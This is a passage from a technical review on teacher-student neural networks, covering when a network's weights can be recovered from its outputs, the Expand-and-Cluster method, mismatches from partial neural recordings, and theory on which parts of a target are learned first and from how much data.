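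Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) give an elementary proof in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*. If two networks agree everywhere, subtracting one from the other leaves a sum of tanh curves that is always zero. Curves with different weight vectors and biases can't cancel one another unless those weights and biases differ only in sign, so every neuron in one network must have a counterpart in the other. The networks only need to agree on a small region of the input space, because tanh is analytic, meaning that its values on a small region determine it everywhere.

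Random weights satisfy Sussmann's conditions with probability one, but trained weights may not. A zero-error student that is larger than its teacher always violates them, because the teacher computes the same function with fewer neurons. Such a student can therefore contain duplicate and silent neurons.

Later theorems cover other networks under stricter conditions. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), Fefferman and Markel extended the result to tanh networks with many layers. They assumed that the biases in each layer are non-zero and differ in absolute value, and that the ratio between a unit's weights to any two neurons in the next layer isn't a simple fraction. Almost all networks meet these conditions.

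Some deep ReLU networks have extra freedom, meaning that their weights can change in ways beyond reordering and rescaling without affecting the output. For example, a neuron in a later layer may never receive a positive sum, and then its weights have no effect. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes several sources of this freedom. Its experiments suggest that the freedom becomes more common as networks get deeper and less common as they get wider. Rolnick and Kording showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) that one can often recover the weights up to reordering and rescaling when this extra freedom is absent.

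The theorems require exactly equal outputs, but a trained student only approximates the teacher's outputs. Close outputs don't always mean close weights. In the channels described in the previous section, two neurons' output weights grow without limit while the network's output converges. Bioli and colleagues proved that this can't happen when the outputs of two-layer tanh networks approach those of an irreducible network of the same size. The weights then stay bounded, so by Sussmann's theorem they approach the target's weights, up to the usual symmetries. The result doesn't specify how small the error must be for the weights to be close.

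### How many queries are enough

Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved that for a network with analytic activation functions and $q$ adjustable parameters, the answers to almost any $2q + 1$ queries determine the network's function. A network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 407,050 parameters, so 814,101 queries are enough. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find the weights from the answers.

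No finite number of queries is enough to identify every ReLU network. Three ReLU neurons can produce a function that is zero except for a narrow bump, and such a bump can always fit between the inputs already queried. For ReLUs, Sarangi and colleagues therefore prove the weaker result that any network matching the target's outputs on enough random queries is probably close to the target on average.

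Access to hidden activations makes recovery far easier. If the activation function is invertible, a hidden neuron's weighted input sum can be calculated from its activation, so each input gives one linear equation for the neuron's weights and bias. In the 512-neuron example, each hidden neuron has 784 input weights and a bias, so 785 inputs that give linearly independent equations determine them.

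### Expand-and-Cluster

Martinelli and colleagues developed Expand-and-Cluster, a method for recovering a teacher's weights using only its outputs. Large students rarely reach exactly zero error in practice, and the method is designed to work despite this. An imperfect student contains approximate copies of the teacher's neurons alongside redundant neurons that point in arbitrary directions, and inspecting one student isn't enough to tell them apart. The approximate copies should recur in students trained from different random starting weights, but the redundant neurons should not.

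For a network with one hidden layer, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train students of increasing width for a short time, and choose a width at which the error gets close to zero. Four times the teacher's width was enough in most of the experiments.
2. Train several students of that width, typically 10 or 20, on the teacher's outputs. Reduce the error as far as possible.
3. Pool the hidden neurons of all the students and cluster them by weight vector. For tanh, first flip signs so that opposite vectors can match. For ReLU, compare only directions.
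4. Discard clusters that are small relative to the number of students, and clusters whose members point in different directions.
5. Merge each remaining cluster into one neuron. Take the weight vector from the student with the lowest error, and add up the output weights of any duplicates within that student.
6. Fine-tune the resulting network on the teacher's outputs.

For activation functions such as ReLU, the researchers also use linear regression to add the linear term missing from reversed copies of teacher neurons.

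In deeper networks, neurons beyond the first hidden layer match the teacher's only when the error is extremely low. The method therefore recovers one layer at a time. Once the first layer is known, its outputs become the inputs for a new set of students.

### Small synthetic teachers

Martinelli and colleagues first tested the method on 150 deliberately difficult teachers with two, four or eight hidden neurons and between 2 and 32 inputs. Many of the neurons had parallel boundaries, so the teachers' outputs formed checkerboard-like patterns. The activation function had no sign or scaling symmetry, so only the order of the neurons was left undetermined.

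Students rarely matched the teacher without the extra width. For one teacher with four neurons and four inputs, none of 20 students of the same size reached zero error, but Expand-and-Cluster recovered the teacher to numerical precision from students at least twice as wide. For another teacher, the researchers compared 1,024 students of the teacher's size with 128 students eight times as wide, using the same total computation for each group. Two of the small students and 72 of the wide ones reproduced the teacher's outputs.

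The method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers when the students were four times as wide as the teachers. The recovered network had exactly the right number of neurons in 111 of these cases and at most four extra in the other seven. Most of the failures involved teachers with many neurons relative to the number of inputs. Their students were still improving slowly when training stopped.

The directions of the teacher's weight vectors also affect how easily a student learns. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) compared teachers whose weight vectors pointed in very different directions with teachers whose vectors lay in a narrow cone. Students reached zero error far more often when the vectors were spread out, whether the networks used ReLU, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) or tanh.

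Students can get stuck in two ways. When a teacher has two ReLU neurons with output weights of opposite sign, both student neurons can settle on the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. A student neuron's boundary can also drift outside the region that contains the data. The neuron then either outputs zero on every training example or is linear across all of them, and its boundary may never return. Teachers with similar neurons mostly caused this second failure. Training the output weights faster, or the hidden biases more slowly, made students succeed more often.

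### Teachers trained on images

Martinelli and colleagues also recovered networks trained to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The students learned from the teachers' numerical scores for all ten classes, because the most likely class alone would not have been enough. In the table, the custom activation function is the one from the synthetic experiments, and the angles correspond to the average cosine distance between true and recovered weight vectors.

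| Training images | Activation function | Teacher neurons | Recovered neurons per teacher neuron | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Custom | 256 | 1.01 | 1.2° |
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.9° |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 1.7° |
| FashionMNIST | Softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 3.1° |
| CIFAR-10 | Custom | 64 | 1.00 | 5.7° |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 4.0° |

For ten of the 15 teachers trained on images, the recovered network had less than 10% more neurons than the teacher. In the worst case, a ReLU teacher trained on CIFAR-10, the recovered network had nearly twice as many neurons as the teacher, although the vectors it found were accurate. The average error can also be low even when a neuron is missing. In one set of results for a 64-neuron softplus teacher, the average cosine distance was 0.011, but one teacher neuron's closest match was about 70° away, and that neuron accounted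 for almost all of the average.

Some weights were impossible to recover from these images. The corner pixels of MNIST have the same value in nearly every picture, so the students' weights for those pixels stayed near their random starting values. The researchers left such pixels out of the clustering. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) makes the general point that changing the first layer's weights along a direction in which the data never vary has no effect on the outputs for those data. In such cases, knowing the teacher's function on the data is not enough to determine its weights.

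The method also worked on a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, where it found the right sizes except for four extra neurons in the last hidden layer. In a comparison on MNIST, standard pruning methods, which train a large network and remove parts of it, didn't achieve both the right size and a low error.

### Choosing better queries

The method initially failed on larger teachers. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, tried to recover the 512-neuron network with about 407,000 parameters, using the 60,000 MNIST images as queries. The students' average squared error was about $10^{-4}$ on these images but about 5 on FashionMNIST, and the students' neurons bore little resemblance to the teacher's. Error on unfamiliar images was therefore a better indicator of successful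 recovery than error on the queries, which could be low even when recovery failed.

Beiser and colleagues suspected that they had too few queries, so they tripled the number by adding altered images. The results depended heavily on the type of alteration. In the table, a cosine distance of 0 means that two weight vectors point the same way, and 1 means that they are perpendicular.

| Queries | Number | Average cosine distance | Largest cosine distance |
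|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 60,000 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| With random rotations | 180,000 | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| Image patches in a grid | 180,000 | 0.0053 | 0.58 |
| With biased noise | 180,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000003 |
| Grid and biased noise | 180,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

Flipping the images or adding ordinary noise, drawn between −1 and 1 for each pixel, also failed. Biased noise uses two sets of altered images, one with every pixel's noise between 0 and 1 and the other between −1 and 0.

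The difference probably comes from the weighted sums of inputs that reach the teacher's hidden neurons. Students can learn where a neuron's activation function bends only if the queries move the neuron's sum across the bend. Ordinary noise has little effect on the sum because the contributions of hundreds of pixels largely cancel. Biased noise has an average of $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}$ per pixel, so it also shifts the sum up or down by half the total of the neuron's weights. Beiser and colleagues measured these sums and found that they varied much more with biased noise. The shift would be small for a neuron whose positive and negative weights balance, so the method may not suit every network.

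The researchers then limited themselves to 5,000 original images. Without altered copies, they could recover teachers with up to 32 neurons. Biased noise raised the limit to 256, and combining it with grids of nine image patches raised it to 512. They say the recovered networks had up to 100 times more parameters than training images, but the ratio is about 81 for the largest teacher. The students actually trained on 180,000 queries, so that teacher had a little over two parameters per query.

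### What the method requires

Researchers studying a large model usually have its weights already, and their harder task is to break those weights down into understandable parts, which a later section covers. Expand-and-Cluster might still help find a simpler network that explains part of a model's behaviour, but its success depends on several conditions that are uncertain or missing in that setting.

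To recover the teacher's weights, the student must be able to compute the target exactly, with the same kind of neurons. The researchers ensured this in their experiments by choosing the teacher. Nobody knows whether a small, understandable network can exactly reproduce any large part of a language model. The student's error must also be extremely low. In the Gemma experiment from the previous section, even a student as wide as the original layer did not reach a low enough error, and it missed many of the layer's neurons.

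The queries have to activate every neuron. Biased noise is easy to add to pixels but has no obvious counterpart for words. Training ten or more students, each several times wider than the target, would also take a lot of compute if the target were large. Martinelli and colleagues say their method is limited to small networks because reaching low errors takes so much compute.

### The right activity with the wrong dynamics

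A similar problem arises in neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks to reproduce recordings of brain activity and then study the trained networks to learn about the brain. A recurrent network's neurons feed into one another over time. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag (1993) proved that the outputs of such networks determine their weights under weak conditions. Their result relies on the outputs for all possible inputs, but neuroscientists usually record only a small fraction of the neurons under a limited set of conditions.

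Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), tested this practice on simulated teachers with known mechanisms. The teachers kept a running total of an input signal, which requires a memory that outlasts the response of a single neuron. Their activity $z$ followed

$$\tau \frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Jz + bu,$$

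where $u$ is the signal, $b$ sets how it enters the network, $J$ contains the connections between neurons, and $\tau$ is the time a single neuron's activity takes to decay.

An eigenvector of $J$ is a pattern of activity that the connections reproduce, multiplied by its eigenvalue $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is real and below one, the pattern decays with a time constant of $\tau/(1-\lambda)$, which is $\tau$ when $\lambda = 0$ and $100\tau$ when $\lambda = 0.99$.

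One teacher was a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity with eigenvalue $\lambda = 1$ sustained itself indefinitely and stored the running total. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern triggered the next and then faded. All its eigenvalues were zero, so no pattern sustained itself, but a signal could last until it reached the end of the chain.

The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each of two teachers and fitted a separate linear student, with five internal variables, to each recording. Both students reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both were line attractors, but only one of the teachers was.

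A common test for a line attractor is the score $\log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2)$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the longest and second-longest time constants. Neuroscientists have taken scores above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account, reports scores of 6.67 for the student of the real line attractor and 6.13 for the student of the chain. In the chain's student, the slowest pattern lasted about 70 times as long as the next slowest. The chain's true score is zero, because all its eigenvalues give the same time constant.

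### Why partial observation causes the mismatch

To find the cause, Qian and colleagues analysed linear teachers driven by random noise. Let $B$ be the teacher's connections, $S$ the covariances of its neurons' activity, and $P$ a matrix that selects the recorded neurons. With unlimited recording time and no penalty on the weights, the student's connections are

$$\hat{A} = P B S P^\top \left( P S P^\top \right)^{-1}.$$

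This is a linear regression that predicts the input to each recorded neuron from the activity of the recorded neurons. If the recording includes every neuron, $\hat{A}$ equals $B$. Otherwise, the regression attributes the influence of unrecorded neurons to recorded ones with correlated activity.

The smallest example has two neurons. The only connection, of strength one, runs from neuron 2 to neuron 1, and both neurons receive independent noise. In suitable units, the variance of neuron 1 is $3/4$ and its covariance with neuron 2 is $1/4$. If only neuron 1 is recorded, the formula gives $\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{4} \big/ \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{3}$. The student's neuron excites itself, although neuron 1 doesn't. Neuron 1's activity lasts longer than its own decay allows because neuron 2 keeps driving it, and a one-neuron student can reproduce this only by exciting itself.

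The error grows with the length of the chain. The next table shows the formula applied to longer chains when only the last neuron is recorded. In the teacher, that neuron always has a self-connection of 0 and a time constant of $\tau$.

| Neurons in the chain | Student's self-connection | Student's time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | $1.5\tau$ |
| 10 | 0.72 | $3.5\tau$ |
| 100 | 0.91 | $11\tau$ |
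| 1,000 | 0.97 | $36\tau$ |

When the recording covers several neurons at the end of a very long chain, the student gets the connections among them right, but it wrongly gives the recorded neuron that receives input from the unrecorded part a self-connection close to one. This self-connection turns the student into a line attractor. Recording for longer wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

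A small student can also recover the wrong mechanism. A chain of five neurons can't hold a signal for as long as a chain of hundreds, so a small student needs a large eigenvalue to produce a long memory. Researchers often choose the smallest model that explains most of the activity, which favours line attractors even when the brain uses another mechanism.

Partial recordings are less of a problem when the teacher's connections are symmetric. The student's eigenvalues then can't exceed the teacher's largest, and if the teacher is a good line attractor, the student will be one too. Students can be misleading when activity in the teacher passes from one pattern to another. In nonlinear networks of this kind, students also acquired stable states and repeating cycles that the teachers lacked. Several standard fitting methods produced such errors, which persisted even when the students had extra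 neurons to represent the unrecorded ones.

Qian and colleagues recommend testing a proposed mechanism by disturbing the neurons directly. In a line attractor, the effect of a push along the self-sustaining pattern persists. In a chain, the effect lasts longer if the push lands near the start, because the activity has farther to travel before it fades.

Knowing part of the wiring can also help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. An unconstrained model largely missed the connections from one group of neurons to another and relied on false feedback within the second group. A model given a list of which connections existed between the groups, but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of their signs and sizes.

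## Which parts of a target are learned first, and at what cost

Methods such as Expand-and-Cluster need students whose error is almost zero. A student that stops earlier, or trains on fewer examples, has usually learned only some parts of its teacher. For linear networks, researchers can calculate the order in which a student learns the teacher's parts. For nonlinear teachers, they can calculate how many examples a student needs to find a hidden direction, and how much of the teacher any student could recover from a given amount of data.

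### Strong patterns first

A deep linear network has two or more layers of weights and no activation function. With two layers and several outputs, it computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the deep network trains differently because its output depends on a product of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training equations for a particular class of starting weights in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

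Suppose the teacher is also linear, with $y = W^* x$. Its matrix splits into singular modes:

$$W^* = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top .$$

Each mode pairs an input pattern $v_\alpha$ with an output pattern $u_\alpha$. The more the input resembles $v_\alpha$, the more of $u_\alpha$ appears in the output, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ sets the strength of the link.

The solution assumes whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have variance one, and a learning rate small enough to treat training as continuous. The initial weights must be small and aligned, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer and the two layers contribute equally to it. The modes then grow independently. If the layers contribute factors $p$ and $q$ to a mode, the student's strength for that mode is $a = pq$, and gradient descent gives

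$$\tau \frac{dp}{dt} = q\,(s - pq), \qquad \tau \frac{dq}{dt} = p\,(s - pq),$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant set by the learning rate. With $p = q$, these combine into $\tau\, da/dt = 2a(s - a)$, and the solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the strength at the start. Growth is slow at first, as it was for the balanced pathways described earlier. The student reaches half of the teacher's strength at

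$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

If a teacher has one mode of strength 3 and another of strength 1, and the student starts both at $a_0 = 0.001$, the student half learns the strong mode after about $1.33\tau$ and the weak one after about $3.45\tau$.

| Time | Share of strong mode learned | Share of weak mode learned |
|---|---|---|
| $1.33\tau$ | 50% | 1.4% |
| $2\tau$ | 98% | 5% |
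| $3.45\tau$ | 100% | 50% |
| $5\tau$ | 100% | 96% |

At $2\tau$, the generalisation error has fallen by 91%, although the student has barely begun to learn the weak mode. A single-layer network would have half learned both modes by about $0.69\tau$, so the order in which the student learns the modes depends on having two layers as well as on the data.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the solution to a small data set that links a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose to their properties. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the one that separates birds from fish, so the network learns the broad distinction first. While it still treats the canary and the salmon alike, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises, then falls as it learns to tell them apart. Someone who inspected the network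 before that fall would correctly find a mechanism that links flight to animals in general, but the mechanism would soon disappear. A single-layer network never goes through this stage.

The theory predicts the modes but not the individual hidden neurons. Rotating the hidden layer's activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the output unchanged, and training from small random weights produces an arbitrary rotation. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than the teacher has modes, the student ends up with only the strongest modes.

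The starting conditions are restrictive, so Saxe and colleagues also trained networks from small random weights on 32 inputs that each had 1,000 properties. Linear networks followed the predicted curves closely. A tanh network learned the same modes along similar curves, though they expect this agreement to depend on the task.

A large imbalance between the layers' weights can make the student learn strong and weak modes almost together. Jarvis and colleagues derived a solution for layers with a weight imbalance $\lambda$, in which the rate $2s$ becomes $\sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}$. With no imbalance, the two modes in the example have rates of 6 and 2. With $\lambda = 20$, the rates would be 20.9 and 20.1. According to Simon and colleagues, the bias toward strong modes gets stronger with smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier updates and a penalty on large weights.

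### Finding one hidden direction

In a single-index model, the target depends on a high-dimensional input only through one direction: $y = f(z)$, where $z = w^* \cdot x/\sqrt{N}$. In a multi-index model, such as a teacher with a few hidden neurons, it depends on several directions. The student's main difficulty is often finding these directions among the $N$ input dimensions.

How hard this is depends on the shape of $f$. One can write $f$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin $\mathrm{He}_1(z) = z$, $\mathrm{He}_2(z) = z^2 - 1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3(z) = z^3 - 3z$ and are uncorrelated when $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The information exponent $k$ is the lowest nonzero degree in the sum. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) showed that $k$ controls how many examples online learning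 needs. The student in that paper is one neuron with the teacher's activation function and a weight vector of standard length, so the error depends only on the overlap $R$.

Compare the targets $z^3$ and $z^3 - 3z$. The first equals $\mathrm{He}_3(z) + 3\,\mathrm{He}_1(z)$, so its information exponent is 1. The second is $\mathrm{He}_3(z)$ alone, so its exponent is 3. The errors are

$$\epsilon_g = 9(1 - R) + 6(1 - R^3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon_g = 6(1 - R^3).$$

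With 10,000 inputs, a random weight vector starts at an overlap $R$ of about 0.01. At that point, the first error falls as $R$ increases at a rate of about 9, and the second at a rate of $18R^2 = 0.0018$, so dropping the linear term makes the initial signal 5,000 times weaker. The error on the hard target also barely changes as learning progresses. When the overlap has grown tenfold, to 0.1, the error has fallen by only 0.1%.

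In general, the average update increases $R$ at a rate proportional to $R^{k-1}$. Each example also moves $R$ at random, which limits the learning rate. After $\alpha N$ examples, the random moves add up to about $\eta\sqrt{\alpha/N}$. They exceed the initial overlap of $1/\sqrt{N}$ unless $\eta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. For $k = 3$, growth from the average update also requires $\eta\alpha$ to reach about $\sqrt{N}$. Both conditions can hold only if $\alpha$ is at least about $N$, so learning takes at least about $N^2$ examples. The next table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

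| Information exponent | Example targets | Examples needed | For 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z^3$, ReLU | $N$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $z^2$, $\lvert z \rvert$ | $N \log N$ | 7,000 |
| 3 | $z^3 - 3z$ | $N^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| $k \ge 3$ | $\mathrm{He}_k(z)$ | $N^{k-1}$ | $1{,}000^{k-1}$ |

Once the overlap is well above zero, the student needs only about $N$ more examples, whatever the exponent. When Ben Arous and colleagues trained a student on the hard target with 3,000 inputs and 90 million examples, it used most of the examples searching for the direction. Students that started at an overlap of 0.5 approached the teacher quickly on both $z^2$ and $z^3 - 3z$.

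A mismatch between the two activation functions can stop the student before it fully aligns with the teacher. The signal at each degree is proportional to the product of the teacher's and the student's Hermite coefficients. If the two coefficients have the same sign at degree two but opposite signs at degree four, the error can be lowest at an overlap of $1/\sqrt{2}$, and the student's vector then settles at 45° to the teacher's. If the teacher is $z^2 - 1$ and the student is linear, the average update does not depend on the teacher's direction.

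### How one direction reveals another

With several hidden directions, the student's progress on one can create the signal for the next. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets on inputs of $+1$ and $-1$:

$$h_1 = z_1 z_2 z_3, \qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3 .$$

Here $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are three of the $N$ inputs, and the student starts with no information about which three. Any method that combines fixed features, as a lazy network does, needs at least about $N^3$ examples for either target. A two-layer network in the rich regime can learn $h_2$ from a number of examples proportional to $N$, but not $h_1$.

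The update rule shows why. The average signal for a neuron's weight on input $z_2$ is proportional to the average of the remaining error times $g'(w \cdot x)\, z_2$. At the start the weights are close to zero, $g'$ is nearly constant, and this average is close to zero for both targets. But $h_2$ contains $z_1$ on its own, so the student soon develops a weight $w_1$ on that input. The slope is now a function of $z_1$, and since $z_1$ takes only two values, it has the form $c_0 + c_1 z_1$. Multiplying the target's second term by the slope and by $z_2$ gives an average of

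$$\left\langle z_1 z_2\,(c_0 + c_1 z_1)\, z_2 \right\rangle = c_1 .$$

The weight on $z_2$ therefore starts to grow, as long as $c_1$ isn't zero. (An S-shaped neuron needs a bias for this, because otherwise its slope is the same at $w_1$ and $-w_1$.) With weights on both inputs, the slope also contains $z_1 z_2$, so the weight on $z_3$ starts to grow in the same way. With the target $h_1$, no input can be learned first, so the student has to find all three together.

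A target has the merged-staircase property if one can order its terms so that each adds at most one new input. Abbe and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a target without this property can't be learned from a number of examples proportional to $N$, and that almost every target with it can. The exceptions have coefficients that preserve a symmetry between inputs.

For other targets, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, defined the leap as the largest number of new inputs the student must find at once when it learns the target's terms in the best possible order. They conjectured that online learning takes about $N^{L-1}$ steps for a leap $L$ of at least 2, and proved this for a class of targets with Gaussian inputs and a modified training procedure. For a single direction with Gaussian inputs, the leap of $\mathrm{He}_k$ is $k$, the same as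 its information exponent.

Adding a term to a target can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to learn it. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, the product of six inputs takes about $100^5$, or ten billion, steps to learn. Adding the product of the first three reduces the leap from six to three and the number of steps to about $100^2$, or 10,000. In a simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, where each product contained the one before. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each new product.

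### Why a second look at the data helps

These costs apply to online learning. Abbe and colleagues had conjectured that reusing examples could reduce the number needed to no lower than about $N^{L/2}$. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* disproved this by showing that, for a broad class of targets, two gradient steps on one batch of about $N$ examples are enough to find the hidden directions.

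When training reuses an example, the neuron's sum already depends on that example's label, and so does the slope $g'$. The update therefore contains powers of the label such as $y^2$ and $y^3$, which can correlate with a direction even when $y$ does not. For the target $y = z^3 - 3z$, the averages of $y\,z$ and $y^2 z$ are both zero, but the average of $y^3 z$ is 324.

This can't work for an even target such as $\mathrm{He}_4(z)$. Any function of its labels has the same value at $z$ and $-z$, so the average of that function times $z$ is zero. Simulations with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples were consistent with this. On $\mathrm{He}_3$, the student that reused its batch had a clear overlap after two steps, while the student that used fresh batches learned nothing. On $\mathrm{He}_4$, neither student made progress.

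Even target functions need more training steps, but the number of steps does not necessarily grow as a higher power of $N$. According to *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), a two-layer network that reuses batches can learn single-index polynomials from about $N$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The relevant quantity is the generative exponent, the smallest information exponent obtainable by transforming the labels. The information exponent therefore describes how many examples one way of training needs, and it can greatly overstate how hard the target is to learn.

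### The best that any student could do

Researchers separate the limits of an algorithm from the limits of the data by analysing a Bayes-optimal student, which is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution of the teacher's weights. It averages the predictions from every possible setting of the weights, counting each in proportion to its probability given the training examples. No other student trained on the same data can have a lower average squared error, but computing this average directly is usually impossible for a large network.

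*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) carries out this analysis for a teacher that outputs the majority sign of its $K$ hidden neurons. It compares the optimum with approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better than approximate message passing in this setting.

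With two hidden neurons and Gaussian weights, specialisation begins at about 2.04 examples per input dimension. Below that point, the best estimates of the teacher's two weight vectors are identical. Even an ideal student can't tell the neurons apart until it has more data, whereas the plateau in online learning ends with more training. Aubin and colleagues showed that linear networks have no such transition.

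In two other cases, the data contain an answer that the algorithm misses:

- **Two neurons with weights of $+1$ or $-1$.** The data determine the teacher's function from 1.54 examples per input, but message passing finds it only from 1.99.
- **Many neurons with Gaussian weights, though far fewer than inputs.** The optimal student specialises at about $7.65K$ examples per input, or 7.65 examples per hidden weight. Its error then drops abruptly from a plateau of about 0.28. Message passing stays on the plateau until the number of examples per input is at least of order $K^2$.

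The large gap in the second case is strong evidence that efficient training can miss a specialised solution that the data support. It isn't a proof, because message passing is only conjectured to be the best efficient algorithm.

### Wide teachers

If the width of the hidden layer grows in proportion to the input dimension $N$, the number of weights grows as $N^2$, and so does the amount of data needed to learn them. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) derived the optimal error for teachers with a quadratic activation function. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) developed an approximate theory for general activation functions. The theory relies on unproved assumptions from physics, but its predictions agreed closely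 with simulations.

The theory has two phases. With too few examples, the student learns only two combinations of the teacher's weights:

$$\sum_i v^*_i w^*_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i v^*_i\, w^*_i w^{*\top}_i .$$

When the output weights are all equal, these are the totals that Zhou and colleagues' wide students matched early in online training. Here too, the student's neurons have almost no overlap with individual teacher neurons. The terms of degree three and higher in the teacher's activation function act as noise, because the student can learn them only by aligning with individual teacher neurons. With enough examples, the optimal student does align with them, and its error falls faster.

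For a ReLU teacher with half as many neurons as inputs, Gaussian weights and slightly noisy labels, the transition comes at about $5.54N^2$ examples. With 150 inputs, that is about 125,000 examples for 11,250 hidden weights, or 11 per weight. The activation function determines what happens before and at the transition:

- If it is quadratic and the weights are Gaussian, the student never specialises, just as Zhou and colleagues' students didn't with a quadratic function.
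- If it is odd, the second combination doesn't affect the output. The error stays flat until the transition and then drops suddenly.

In a follow-up analysis, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) found several transitions as the amount of data grows.

Finding the specialised solution can again be much harder than showing that it exists. For some teachers, the algorithms Barbier and colleagues tested, including Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, either failed to reach it from random weights or took time that seemed to grow exponentially with $N$. When the teacher's output weights varied continuously, the evidence was inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues' students did specialise from random weights, but they received fresh examples throughout training, whereas Barbier and colleagues' students had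 a fixed set.

### Reading a partly trained student

When a researcher can't find a teacher's neurons in a student, the cause may be a failure of training or a shortage of data. Barbier and colleagues' simulations suggest a way to tell which when the teacher is known. They started a student with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons at the teacher's own weights, then ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weight settings in proportion to their probability given the data. With 20,000 examples, the student's overlap with individual teacher neurons fell to zero, but with 200,000 the student stayed aligned with them.

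In the first case, so many other weight settings fit the examples that an interpreter shouldn't expect the student's neurons to match the teacher's, even if the student predicts as well as the data allow. If the student stays aligned but ordinary training never reaches alignment, the algorithm is the more likely cause. Gradient descent can't replace the sampling method in this test, because with noiseless labels a student that starts at the teacher's weights has no error to correct and would stay there even with only one example.

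The stage of training affects which description of a student is useful. Early on, a wide student may have learned sums over the teacher's neurons, and a linear student may have learned only the strongest modes. A researcher would then miss this structure in a list of what each neuron does, but could see it in the directions and totals in the student's weights. It may not be possible to tell from the error alone when a component starts to form. Without a known teacher, a researcher can look for the component in the finished network and then measure it in copies saved during training.

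Predicting the order in which a network will learn the parts of a target is harder. Simon and colleagues note that no unified theory yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights. For targets outside the families that researchers have solved, interpreters have to measure the order in which the network learns the parts.

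## More realistic inputs and architectures

Most of the calculations so far assume inputs with independent components and networks with one hidden layer. The components of photographs and sentences depend on each other, and transformers have more than one hidden layer. Theorists have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, but they can usually calculate less when they do. For some settings they still have equations for the whole of training, while for others they can predict only the final error, the number of examples needed, or the arrangement of a network's activations.

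### Images with a few hidden variables

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but researchers estimate that the digits vary in only about 14 independent ways. CIFAR10 images have 3,072 pixel values each and vary in an estimated 35 or so independent ways.

Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, built this property into a teacher-student model, the hidden manifold model. Each example begins with $D$ latent variables $c_1, \dots, c_D$, which are independent Gaussian numbers. A fixed matrix $F$ mixes them into $N$ sums, and a fixed curve $f$ turns each sum into a pixel:

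$$x_i = f(u_i), \qquad u_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \sum_{r=1}^{D} F_{ir}\, c_r .$$

The teacher is a two-layer network that computes the label from the latent variables $c$, while the student receives only the pixels $x$. This imitates image classification, where the label depends more on what the picture shows than on any particular pixel.

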